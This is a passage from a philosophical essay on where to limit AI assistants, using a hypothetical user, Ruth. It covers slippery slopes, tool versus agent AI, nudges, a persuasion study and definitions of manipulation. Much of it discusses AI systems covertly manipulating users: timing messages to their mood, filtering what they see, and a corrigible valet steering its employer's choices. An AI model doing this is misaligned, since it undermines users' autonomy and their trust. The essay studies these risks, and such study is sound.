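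What Ruth should do also depends on what she wants. Elson contrasts binary desires, which are either satisfied or not, with comparative ones, which are for more or less of something. His example of a binary desire is a shepherd's wish for a cairn, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills. Suppose a cairn takes exactly 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour to move, and nightfall is ten hours away. The shepherd can watch television for two and a half hours, but then he has to start, because 14 stones are worth nothing to him. The self-torturer's wish for less pain has no such threshold. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) similarly argues that our interest in avoiding pain is "not vague but merely graded".

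If Ruth's wish to run her own life is like the wish for a cairn, there is a level of control below which she has lost what she cared about, and she should stay well above it. If it is more like the wish to avoid pain, every click takes away a little of what she cares about, and she has to decide how much to give up for convenience. She has a reason to stop in both cases, but she is looking for the point where help turns into control only in the first.

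### Whether people would hold the line

Suppose a regulator caps the dial at 20. One critic asks why the cap isn't 21. Another accepts 20 but expects the cap to be 60 within three years. Williams (1995) distinguishes these complaints in *Which slopes are slippery?*. The first critic is making an "arbitrary result" argument, objecting to the fact that there is a slope at all. The second is making a "horrible result" argument, objecting to what lies at the bottom. Williams's example of a horrible result argument concerns spare fertilised eggs from IVF. Opponents argue that if the law lets scientists experiment on these eggs for a limited period, there will be a natural progression to longer and longer periods, and finally to experiments on developed embryos.

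The complaint about 21 is easier to answer. The regulator needs a reason for having a cap and for putting it somewhere low on the dial. It doesn't need to show that 20 is better than 21, just as two friends who agree to meet at seven don't have to show that seven is better than 7:01.

That answer does not address the prediction of 60. *Living on a Slippery Slope* points out that people may still slide even when there is a good reply to the logical version of the argument. Volokh (2003) makes the same point about law in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, where he asks whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line where you would. He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Volokh was writing about politics and courts, but the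 word "others" also fits AI assistants well, because Ruth may agree to have her notifications sorted while the company decides what the next update does.

The strength of a slippery-slope warning depends on how plausibly the first step would lead to the later ones. Volokh's main example is a register of gun owners that might lead to confiscation. The register could change attitudes to gun ownership, give campaigners momentum, or seem too minor to fight over. It could put people off buying guns, so that fewer voters own one. The police would also know which houses to search, and might gain legal grounds to do so. Volokh finds only the last two at all plausible in this case.

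Several of his mechanisms have plausible counterparts in assistants:

- **Lower costs.** An assistant that sorts every notification has already read them all. Its developer could make it hide some with very little extra work.
- **Tolerance of small changes.** People have limited time and don't investigate minor changes. OpenAI's dots went from off to on by default for large organisations in nine weeks, which is the sort of change many people would never look into.
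- **Changed attitudes.** In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a later serialisation of the article, Volokh suggests that people may infer from a rule's existence that its justification is sound. Users might similarly assume that a default setting is one that somebody has checked.
- **Moving the middle.** In an experiment that Volokh describes, half the people who compared a cheap camera with a mid-range one thought the mid-range one the better deal. When the experimenters added an expensive model, people favoured the mid-range camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Messages timed to Ruth's mood might likewise look moderate once fully arranged surroundings are on sale.

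This list is not evidence that assistants will slide. One change of default does not establish a trend, and OpenAI had earlier moved the other way when it replaced its unprompted daily briefing with tasks that users set up themselves. Volokh thinks slippery slopes are unlikely in a simplified world where voters are fully rational, have unlimited time, and each have one favourite policy and like others less the further they are from it. He worries about slopes because real voters are not like that, and buyers of assistants presumably aren't either.

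*Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* objects that these arguments rely on our being bad at making distinctions and sticking to them. If we are, then we are probably also bad at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, which suggests, by the same reasoning, that we should stop using them altogether. This seems too strong, since people can check whether a particular mechanism is present. But the objection does count against rejecting a useful assistant merely because worse ones are imaginable.

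Volokh recognises that people who fear a slippery slope may reject a useful first step because they don't trust others to stop there. He suggests that firm limits on government can make modest regulation easier to accept, since voters worry less about what comes next. A similar limit might make assistants more useful. If Ruth knew that her assistant could never hide anything, she would have less reason to keep it out of her email.

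### Lines that are easy to see

Some limits hold better than others. Suppose Ruth, with her dial at 0, would be happy to go up to 5 but no further. After a few months she is used to 5, and 10 seems fine. If each setting makes her comfortable with one five clicks higher, twenty such moves take her to 100, which she would have refused at first. If she foresees this, she might decide not to start, but then she loses the benefits of setting 5, which she wanted and would probably have been right to accept.

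She could instead fix the limit at 5 now and make it hard to change, for example by giving her sister the password and telling her to refuse anything higher. A line that people commit to in this way, at a point that stands out from its neighbours, is called a Schelling fence. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating by choosing the option that stands out most.

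Nothing marks setting 5 as an obvious place to stop. When Ruth wants to try 6, she will compare it with 5 and prefer 6. "It hides nothing" is a better limit because, once she gives it up, there is no other obvious place to stop. She will therefore be choosing between keeping the rule and having no rule she can trust, which gives her a stronger reason to hold back than the difference between one setting and the next.

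Conspicuous lines also help groups. Developers, regulators and users may prefer different settings between 0 and 30. If they agree on 12, everyone who wanted 15 has a reason to reopen the question, and nobody has a special reason to defend 12. By contrast, they can all recognise a breach of "hides nothing", even if many would have preferred a slightly looser rule.

Such a line may be in the wrong place. A strict ban on hiding, for example, would also rule out filters for fraudulent messages, which most people want. Exceptions don't always undermine a rule, though. Email programs have moved spam into a separate folder for decades, and their users don't generally conclude that the program may hide their news as well. The spam folder is by now a familiar exception, and users can open it and look. A bigger problem is who can change the limit. Ruth's sister has no interest in raising it, but a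 company that sells the assistant might. If the company can do so with a software update, the limit depends largely on the company keeping its promise.

### A limit set by weighing costs

Another way to justify a limit is to add up the gains and risks of each step. The eight versions have no natural order, so suppose a company sells them in bundles. Bundle 1 is the calculator, bundle 2 adds the overspending alerts, and so on until bundle 8 has everything. The figures below are invented, though the £130 for negotiated bills is loosely based on the £132 a year that Ruth saves with cheaper broadband.

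The benefit is what a feature is worth to Ruth in a year. The loss is what she would pay to undo the harm if she knew everything the feature had done, including what it had kept from her. The expected loss is that amount multiplied by the probability of the loss.

| Feature added | Benefit | Chance × size of loss | Expected loss | Net gain | Total for the bundle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
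| 1. Calculator | £20 | none | £0 | £20 | £20 |
| 2. Overspending alerts | £60 | 5% × £100 | £5 | £55 | £75 |
| 3. Budget advice | £120 | 10% × £200 | £20 | £100 | £175 |
| 4. Reordered notifications | £50 | 10% × £200 | £20 | £30 | £205 |
| 5. Negotiated bills | £130 | 10% × £500 | £50 | £80 | £285 |
| 6. Filtered news and adverts | £90 | 10% × £600 | £60 | £30 | £315 |
| 7. Messages timed to mood | £110 | 20% × £700 | £140 | −£30 | £285 |
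| 8. Arranged surroundings | £160 | 30% × £2,000 | £600 | −£440 | −£155 |

The total is highest at bundle 6, so on these figures Ruth should accept the news filter and refuse the messages timed to her mood. Nothing special happens between bundles 6 and 7, but adding the next feature would lower the total, which is enough to justify setting the limit there.

The result depends heavily on the losses, which are the least certain figures in the table. If all the expected losses change by the same factor and the benefits stay as they are, the best stopping point moves a long way:

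| Expected losses | Best bundle | Its total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter of the estimate | 8 | £516.25 |
| Half the estimate | 7 | £432.50 |
| As estimated | 6 | £315 |
| Twice the estimate | 5 | £190 |
| Three times the estimate | 3 | £125 |

Two people could agree on every benefit and on the whole method but still disagree about where to stop. One who thinks the losses are small would end up with no limit, while one who fears them would let the AI go no further than budget advice.

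Errors in these estimates are also more likely to understate losses than to overstate them. Volokh warns that people judge a policy too kindly when its benefits are quick, visible and easy to count but its costs are spread out or fall on people who don't notice them. Ruth can see £11 a month coming off her broadband bill, but she can't report the loss of an article she never saw. If the company estimated losses from complaints, the products that hide the most could appear the safest, and the calculated stopping point would be too far along the scale.

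Changing single estimates can produce odder results. Suppose the filter's expected loss is £120 and that of the mood-timed messages is £70. Adding the filter now lowers the total by £30, but then adding the messages raises it by £40, so the totals for bundles 5, 6 and 7 are £285, £255 and £295. Someone who stopped before the first step that lowered the total would stop at 5 and miss the best bundle, a situation Elson calls "darker before the dawn". Ruth would do even better with the messages but not the filter, for a total of £325. So if a company can sell the features separately, weighing costs may lead to a list of permitted features rather than a single point on the scale.

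Tenenbaum and Raffman would object to this exercise. In a passage Elson quotes, they deny that people with vague projects can simply attach weights to their aims and derive a ranking. They may be right that no one knows what running her own life is worth to her in pounds, but rough numbers can still rule out some stopping points. Bundle 8 comes out best only if the original losses were overestimated almost fourfold, so Ruth could reject it without knowing whether to stop at 3 or 6.

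The calculation can also include the risk of sliding. Suppose that if Ruth accepts bundle 6, the chance that the company later moves her to bundle 8 rises by ten percentage points. On the original figures that move would cost her £470, so the extra risk has an expected cost of £47. This is more than the filter's net gain of £30, so the best place to stop is now bundle 5. That is also the last bundle that hides nothing from her, so in this case the calculation and the fence give the same stopping point.

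## Stopping at systems that only inform

The simplest limit to state is that a system may calculate and display information but never act. Ruth's assistant could analyse her spending in any depth, but she would still move the money, sign the contracts and write the messages herself. Like "hides nothing", this limit is easy to distinguish from similar ones, and a developer can enforce much of it by never giving the system a password or a bank card.

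### The case for tools

A system that only informs is usually called "tool AI". The best-known argument for it is in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explains why Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents.

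On his definition, both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. Suppose P is the amount Ruth saves by December, D is a year of her payments, and A is cancelling her gym membership. An agent would cancel it, while a tool would show her that cancelling saves £35 a month and that cutting takeaways is the next best option, and she could ignore both.

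Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one. He thought almost all software already worked like this or easily could, because programmers can usually separate the calculation from whatever follows it. A tool isn't instructed to get its recommended action carried out, so he saw no reason to expect a deceptive summary. That reasoning no longer holds if training rewards the system for what users go on to choose. People can also check a tool's answers before acting on them. He was much more pessimistic about superhuman agents. Even if 100 highly qualified people had approved the argument that an agent's goals were safe, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%.

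*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of his essay, also addresses the worry that a tool would need to act to gather data. Karnofsky wanted the tool to treat its data as fixed and explain what else it would collect. Once people had seen that the steps worked, they could let it skip some of the human reviews. This is sensible engineering, but a tool might gradually stop being just a tool this way. A system administrator who commented on the essay described doing this at work, first writing a program that answers a question, then letting it act with as little human input as possible once it answers reliably.

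### Choosing what to display

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied later that year, and much of his reply concerns the summary. "Show the user the results clearly" is short in English, but a programmer has to turn it into a rule for choosing one explanation out of many. A line on a map is enough to explain a route, but the full explanation of a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of positions. The system has to leave out nearly all of it, so it needs a standard for deciding what to keep.

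Each obvious standard for scoring the system's explanations has a problem, as Ruth's finances illustrate. If the system scores them by how accurate her beliefs turn out to be, it might tell her that she will overspend by £80 next month, because hearing this will discourage her and make the prediction come true. If it scores them by how much she saves, a false explanation that leads her to save more can score higher than a true one. If it scores them by how pleased she is, it will flatter her.

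This is a good objection to any system that chooses its words by predicting their effect on the reader. But a tool could instead print the ten highest-scoring options and their scores in a fixed format, without predicting anything about Ruth. She would find that harder to use, and for a complicated plan it might be useless. Yudkowsky accepted that sending plans through a person might gain some safety, though he admitted he had not got far in working out exactly what it gained.

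The blog post *Tools versus agents* imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Someone who sees both plans described honestly can easily choose between them. But Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, cites the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or present it in the most attractive light. Gwern adds that people check a tool less as they come to trust it more.

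### The pressure to let tools act

Gwern's own argument is that tools will lose out to agents, for an economic reason and a technical one.

The economic reason is that people slow things down. If human oversight takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the process. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In chess contests that paired humans with computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, including misclicks. Customers also want directions only as a way to reach their destination.

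The technical reason is that an agent can do whatever a tool can by choosing only to communicate. So it should perform at least as well, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. Gwern also points out that a system learns better if it can choose which data to study and how long to think about each problem, and that these choices are actions too.

That second point seems weaker as an objection to a ban on acting. Choosing which part of a photograph to examine closely may make a program more intelligent without giving it any authority outside the computer, such as access to someone's bank account. The ban only concerns that outside authority.

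Later events have supported the economic argument. According to *AGI isn't just a technology*, someone needed only a few weeks in 2020 to connect OpenAI's language model to a command line and try to make it run by itself. OpenAI now sells dots, which work between conversations. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the shift from tools to agents, so it isn't inevitable for every product. But a company that sells only tools will probably keep losing customers to companies that sell agents.

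A tool might even recommend that its owner let it act. *Tools want to become agents* observes that a planner should make the best use of its owner's resources, and that the planner itself is one of the most effective. Ruth's tool could correctly advise her to let it negotiate her broadband contract. A ban on acting would therefore have to stop Ruth from taking good advice, as well as stop the system from acting uninvited.

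### Bounded services and Scientist AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that a very capable AI has to resemble a single mind pursuing goals. He traces that picture to idealised models of human decision-makers. In his alternative, AI provides services that each perform a particular task, which can include developing new services. Agents are then one product among others, and progress doesn't depend on them. Ruth could use one service to find energy tariffs, another to compare them and a third to check the contract, without handing her finances to any of them.

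Drexler takes the importance of worries about agents for granted, according to a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*. His scheme limits the size of a service's job but doesn't ban acting, so a service that switches Ruth's supplier and then stops would fit. The weakness is that somebody can connect the services. A program that reads Ruth's email, one that ranks her options and one that makes bookings could together do most of what version 8 does, though each has a narrow task.

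In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. They intended it to explain the world instead of imitating or pleasing people. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be true.

The Scientist AI proposal responds to the pressure Gwern describes by accepting that others will build agents anyway. Scientist AI could then work as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and a separate check could block the action if that probability was too high. It could also help human researchers, including those working on AI safety. A system that only answers questions would therefore still have a use in a market full of agents. But the agent and guardrail together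 form a system that does act, and the guardrail needs a definition of harm. That definition could easily include paying a fraudster, but it would include an assistant declining a dinner invitation to keep its owner on her diet only if somebody had already decided that this went too far.

### Steering people without acting

Google Maps only gives directions, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic it is measuring. Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere accuse navigation apps of making local congestion worse. If Ruth carries out every recommendation she receives, the outcome is much the same as if the system had acted directly.

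She may not need an explicit recommendation, either. Choice architecture is how options are presented to someone, including their order, their wording and what happens if the person does nothing. A nudge uses it to change behaviour without changing which options are available. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, gives the standard example of an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan but lets them opt out. More staff end up with a pension, though nobody is forced to have one.

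The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudges, argues that they are inevitable because every choice must be presented in some way. If so, an assistant that only informs will steer people whatever its designer does. Koralus thinks this argument proves too little. For many choices, different presentations produce about the same results, and psychologists struggle to find large, reliable effects. He also cites research from 2022 that found no remaining evidence for nudging after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Nor does a presentation have to be designed to steer anyone, just as an old city can have a layout that nobody planned. Ruth's savings accounts must appear in some order, but a designer can list them alphabetically or choose the order that makes her most likely to pick the first.

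In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for a more flexible kind of nudge. An ordinary nudge, such as putting the salad in front of the lasagne in a canteen, is the same for everybody. A hypernudge uses data about each person to rearrange their options, and keeps rearranging them based on the person's responses. Version 7 does this with the timing of its messages. If Ruth ignores a suggestion at breakfast but accepts one late on a Sunday, the next will arrive late on a Sunday.

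Weak average results for ordinary nudges don't show how well an adaptive system would work, because it can drop whatever fails on Ruth and keep what succeeds. That possibility is worth testing, but it isn't evidence that such systems are powerful. A separate problem is that people can't easily compare what these systems show them. Koralus points out that if one person sees a warning about sugar and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to complain about. He thinks a general notice that an app may contain nudges would be about as useful as a cookie banner.

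### How far conversation can move people

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI can change minds through text alone. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

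| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters lost to the AI even though the researchers had tried to give them every advantage. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

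The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false.

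A ban on AI systems taking actions would not affect any of this, but a cap on the length of their replies would. Even the slowed AI, though, was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6p. The AI had no control over the money, but it influenced how much people gave. The experiment didn't test whether it could have the same influence on a larger financial decision, such as one about a mortgage.

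Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision.

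These results are good evidence that a system with no power to act can influence people, but much weaker evidence that it can control them. An average shift of 12.9 points does not show how many people would vote or spend differently. The participants talked to an unfamiliar AI about a policy proposal they had not chosen, then returned to their usual friends and news. A personal assistant talks to its user every day, has information about them, and may also select their news. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect, so an assistant could have far more influence than these figures suggest, or not much more.

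Persuasion is also the wrong thing to measure in some cases. An AI that changed someone's mind with true and relevant facts may have been advising them, and the size of the change doesn't distinguish advice from manipulation, whose definition is disputed. Version 6 doesn't have to persuade Ruth to reject the cheap flight to Lisbon, because it never tells her about it.

### Too many choices, or someone else's

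A ban on acting also burdens people who already have too much to decide. Koralus describes a dilemma. People who refuse AI help may face more choices in modern life than they can handle, and so lose agency, the ability to act effectively. If they accept it, they may let the system's framing set their priorities, and so lose autonomy, or self-rule. He calls the second danger "autocomplete for life". Forbidding the assistant to act gives Ruth more work without giving her any more say over which options she sees.

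Koralus's remedy is an AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. It would ask questions that help its user reach a judgment she would keep if she considered the other relevant questions. He calls this state "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. Suppose a man in a hurry plans to use a delivery app to order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and would make the same choice after long reflection. The app shows a large banner about today's most popular dish, and he orders that instead because he is afraid of missing out. The banner may be true, and it removed nothing from the menu, but it led him to replace a choice he would have stood by with one he wouldn't.

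The same test is useful for Ruth's three budgets in version 8. A tutor might ask whether she would still save £320 a month if it meant seeing less of her friends, and whether she had wanted to retire early before the articles began to appear. If her answer changed, she wouldn't have kept the budget.

Koralus admits that manipulators can ask questions too. He concludes that the system would have to seek the truth itself, which makes it what he calls an epistemic agent. His solution therefore goes some way beyond a passive tool, even if it never spends money. Somebody also has to decide which questions are relevant. He grants that a tutor's opinions guide her choice of questions, though her students remain free to answer differently. He wants users to own their systems and to draw the questions from communities they choose to join. This would be better than leaving the choice to a company that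 sells advertising. But it is still a design sketch, and a user would have trouble telling whether the questions were meant to help her think or to lead her to a particular answer.

### Applying the ban to Ruth's assistants

A ban on acting prevents an assistant from signing a contract Ruth hasn't read, paying the wrong person or sending a message she would regret. Its mistakes stay on a screen until she acts on them. An outsider can also check fairly easily whether the ban is being followed, by looking at which accounts and devices the system can access.

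How it treats the eight versions depends on whether the system may display things unprompted or has to wait for a request.

| Version | May display but never act | May only answer requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Calculator | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2. Overspending alerts | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 3. Budget advice | Allowed | Allowed |
| 4. Reordered notifications | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5. Negotiated bills | Forbidden | Forbidden |
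| 6. Filtered news and adverts | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 7. Messages timed to mood | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 8. Arranged surroundings | Forbidden in part | Forbidden |

The looser rule is most clearly wrong to exclude the bill negotiator, which saves Ruth £132 a year within a limit she set. She could still save most of that if the assistant found the deal and waited for her signature, but some offers would expire while she was busy. The rule also allows the news filter and the mood-timed messages, which seem more worrying. Version 8 could no longer handle the groceries and bookings, but it could still choose the articles and draw up the three budgets.

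The stricter rule excludes versions 6 and 7. It also excludes the takeaway alerts, which Ruth set up because she knows she won't remember to ask. That leaves her with a calculator and a budget adviser, and if the adviser always lists the same bank's savings account first, she will probably open it.

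## Stopping at manipulation

Many people would object to the assistant timing its messages to Ruth's mood to get her to agree, even though it never touches her money. This suggests a limit on the kind of influence a system has: it may inform people, advise them and act for them, but it must not manipulate them.

Such a limit would permit the takeaway alerts and the bill negotiator. It would also permit counsel, meaning legitimate influence on someone's beliefs or aims, such as advice or true information. But applying the limit requires distinguishing counsel from manipulation, and philosophers have had trouble doing that even in conversations between two people.

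### Three accounts and their counterexamples

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups. All of them must account for everyday tactics as varied as guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration, peer pressure and making someone doubt her own judgment.

One account is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine, which it probably doesn't. But someone on the receiving end of a guilt trip still thinks about what to do, so a strict reading of "bypass" excludes most ordinary manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose a looser reading, defining manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone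 is a counterexample, because the parent notices every attempt and knows exactly what the teenager wants. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would include too much, such as graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, or dressing up for a job interview.

Another account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unfounded suspicion or misplaced guilt, as Iago does to Othello. But suppose a boy's friends tell him openly and truthfully that they will stop inviting him out unless he smokes. This looks like manipulation, yet they haven't tricked him.

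On the third account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. For example, a doctor might make it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with her. But misdirection can be manipulative without any pressure, as when a car dealer keeps talking about the sound system so that the buyer won't ask about rust. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

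"Trickery or pressure" would cover all these cases but wouldn't explain what they have in common. Robert Noggle suggested in 2025 that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets people to act against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen, who reviews the failed attempts in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), suspects that no definition will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features of manipulation it has and how strongly it has them. These features include exploiting weaknesses, a lack of transparency and unwanted effects on the target.

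If Cohen is right, manipulation has no clear boundary, but a developer could still keep well away from the obvious cases. This would be harder than staying low on Ruth's dial, because manipulation has several features and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

### A definition for machines

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with intentions. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks whether a system's output can count as manipulation when no human user intended the influence. Michael Klenk's account would allow this, because he thinks manipulators can simply be negligent, using whatever works without caring whether it gives people a reason to do what the manipulator wants. A program that tests different times of day and keeps the successful ones comes close to this description.

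In 2023 the AI researcher Micah Carroll and his colleagues drew up four elements of manipulation that can apply to a machine:

- **Incentive.** The system has an incentive for a certain behaviour if that behaviour earns it more reward in training.
- **Intent.** Its behaviour looks like the result of reasoning or planning about how to reach some objective. It doesn't need a humanlike mind.
- **Covertness.** The person doesn't know the specific ways in which the system is trying to change them.
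- **Harm.** The person ends up worse off.

Their definition of manipulation uses only incentive, intent and covertness. As quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a system is manipulative if it behaves "as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human" and does so intentionally and covertly.

There are good reasons to leave harm out of the definition of manipulation. Including it would require somebody to decide which changes in a person's opinions are harmful, and people disagree about that for political as well as personal reasons. Manipulation can also benefit its target. A teacher might manipulate a student into taking a class that opens up new careers, and many people would still think the teacher should have persuaded her honestly.

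The definition requires intent so that accidents don't count. When version 7 of Ruth's assistant is new, it sends messages at random times, and one may reach her when she is tired by accident. Once it has learned to prefer times when she is tired, it acts as if it intended to reach her then.

More recent definitions emphasise different elements. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) focuses on influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) emphasises an undisclosed objective that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. It also lists exploiting weaknesses and tailoring influence to the individual, but doesn't require every feature in every case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation, which works without people's full awareness or understanding, with honest and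 rational argument that leads them to authentically endorse their new beliefs. It also discusses types of persuasion that some people might consider neutral or even beneficial.

### Budget advice, filtered news and timed messages

The definitions agree about Ruth's budget adviser but not about the news filter or the timed messages.

| Account | 3. Budget advice | 6. Filtered news and adverts | 7. Messages timed to mood |
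| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, for each item it removes | Yes, unless Ruth knows how it picks its moments |
| Trickery | No | Perhaps, if she comes to think there are no cheap flights | Perhaps, if her mood makes the suggestion seem better than it is |
| Pressure | No | No | No, since she can refuse at no cost |
| Incentive, intent and covertness | No | Unclear | Yes, unless she knows how it picks its moments |

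The adviser passes only if it selects its facts fairly. Suppose Ruth believes that savings account A pays 4% interest and account B pays 5%, when they really pay 2% and 3%. The adviser tells her the true rate for B and doesn't mention A. Her beliefs are now more accurate, but she switches from B to A and earns one percentage point less. The adviser could have left out A's rate through an honest oversight or because A's bank pays the adviser's maker a commission, and Ruth would see the same true sentence either way.

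The filter is a difficult case for the definition by Carroll and colleagues. It only removes whatever its predictions mark as tempting and doesn't score better when Ruth spends less, so strictly it has no incentive to change her. But it behaves as if it wanted to stop her spending, and the definition's "as if" may be enough to include it. It also matters who asked for the filter. If Ruth chose it and knows what kind of thing it removes, she is more like someone who asks her flatmate to hide the biscuits than someone who is being manipulated.

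A company could make the timed messages less covert by telling users, "We send suggestions when you are most likely to accept them." Under any definition that requires manipulation to be covert, the messages would stop being manipulative once Ruth had read and understood this notice. Under the trickery account, they might still be manipulative, because a tired person can know that she is tired and still agree to something she shouldn't.

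The company might also argue that every message has to arrive at some time, so choosing the time can't be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of argument with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

A better defence of version 7 is that Ruth has already decided to save. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision may be supporting her autonomy, though helping her without manipulation would have been better. The same could be true of an assistant that manipulates Ruth into saving the £200 she chose to save. A ban on manipulation would then forbid something that is, on balance, good for her.

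### The valet and the billionaire

These verdicts take Ruth's aims as given. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Armstrong asks what happens when aims aren't taken as given. He uses "corrigibility" to mean, roughly, helping users while keeping them in control, and illustrates it with a human valet.

The valet's employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding in his will how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He asks for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could change the will by putting charming pictures of one grandnephew on top. Armstrong calls this clearly manipulative. A better valet would bring a representative selection. An even better one would ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on, and select photos relevant to that.

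But the billionaire's answer may be incomplete. Suppose he says he cares only whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate. The valet knows that he also likes flattery, and could get him to admit it with some gentle coaxing. If the valet follows the stated criteria, the will won't reflect everything the billionaire values, but if he quietly selects photos of the flatterers too, he overrules the billionaire's own account of what matters. The valet might even have to manipulate the billionaire to get the admission, and so to learn which values his employer wants to be true to.

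Armstrong then makes the billionaire partly senile. The billionaire wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he underestimates his decline and misremembers what he was like then. It is unclear whether the valet should keep the present man in control, the man he used to be, or the man he thinks he used to be.

In the last variation, the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity, has only vague ideas about what makes one good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could talk about administrative costs, tell moving stories, or concentrate on health, animals or economic development. All of these fit the billionaire's vague ideas, and each could lead to a different donation. With the photos, the valet could at least take a fair sample from the albums, but nobody has a complete set of reasons for giving to charity that he could sample from.

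Ruth would put her budget adviser in the same position if she asked it what she ought to be saving for.

### Gentle methods with the same result

Listing bad methods is easier than defining good ones. Armstrong mentions trickery, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information, and thinks an AI could very plausibly learn to avoid them from examples. Researchers now write detailed lists, such as the rules for recognising 15 strategies in *CogManip* (2026), a set of tests for manipulation in conversations with chatbots. Under one rule, a chatbot is fabricating if it gives the user specific false facts to support its position and its recorded reasoning contains no solid evidence or explicit source. Another rule covers refusing to admit any weakness in a view after the user has pointed out an error.

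Armstrong argues that a list like this can't be enough:

1. A system that may not use harsh methods can look for gentle ones that have the same result.
2. If it can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation, banning harsh methods protects nobody.
3. The limit therefore has to concern the result. It must compare what the person now does, believes or values with some ideal version of that outcome.
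4. To make this comparison, the system has to know the person's true values.

He allows that the system could aim for a range of acceptable outcomes, or know only how the person's values depend on some fact it hasn't yet discovered. But it would still have to do most of the work of finding out what the person values. Once it had done that, it could pursue those values directly, and corrigibility would add little.

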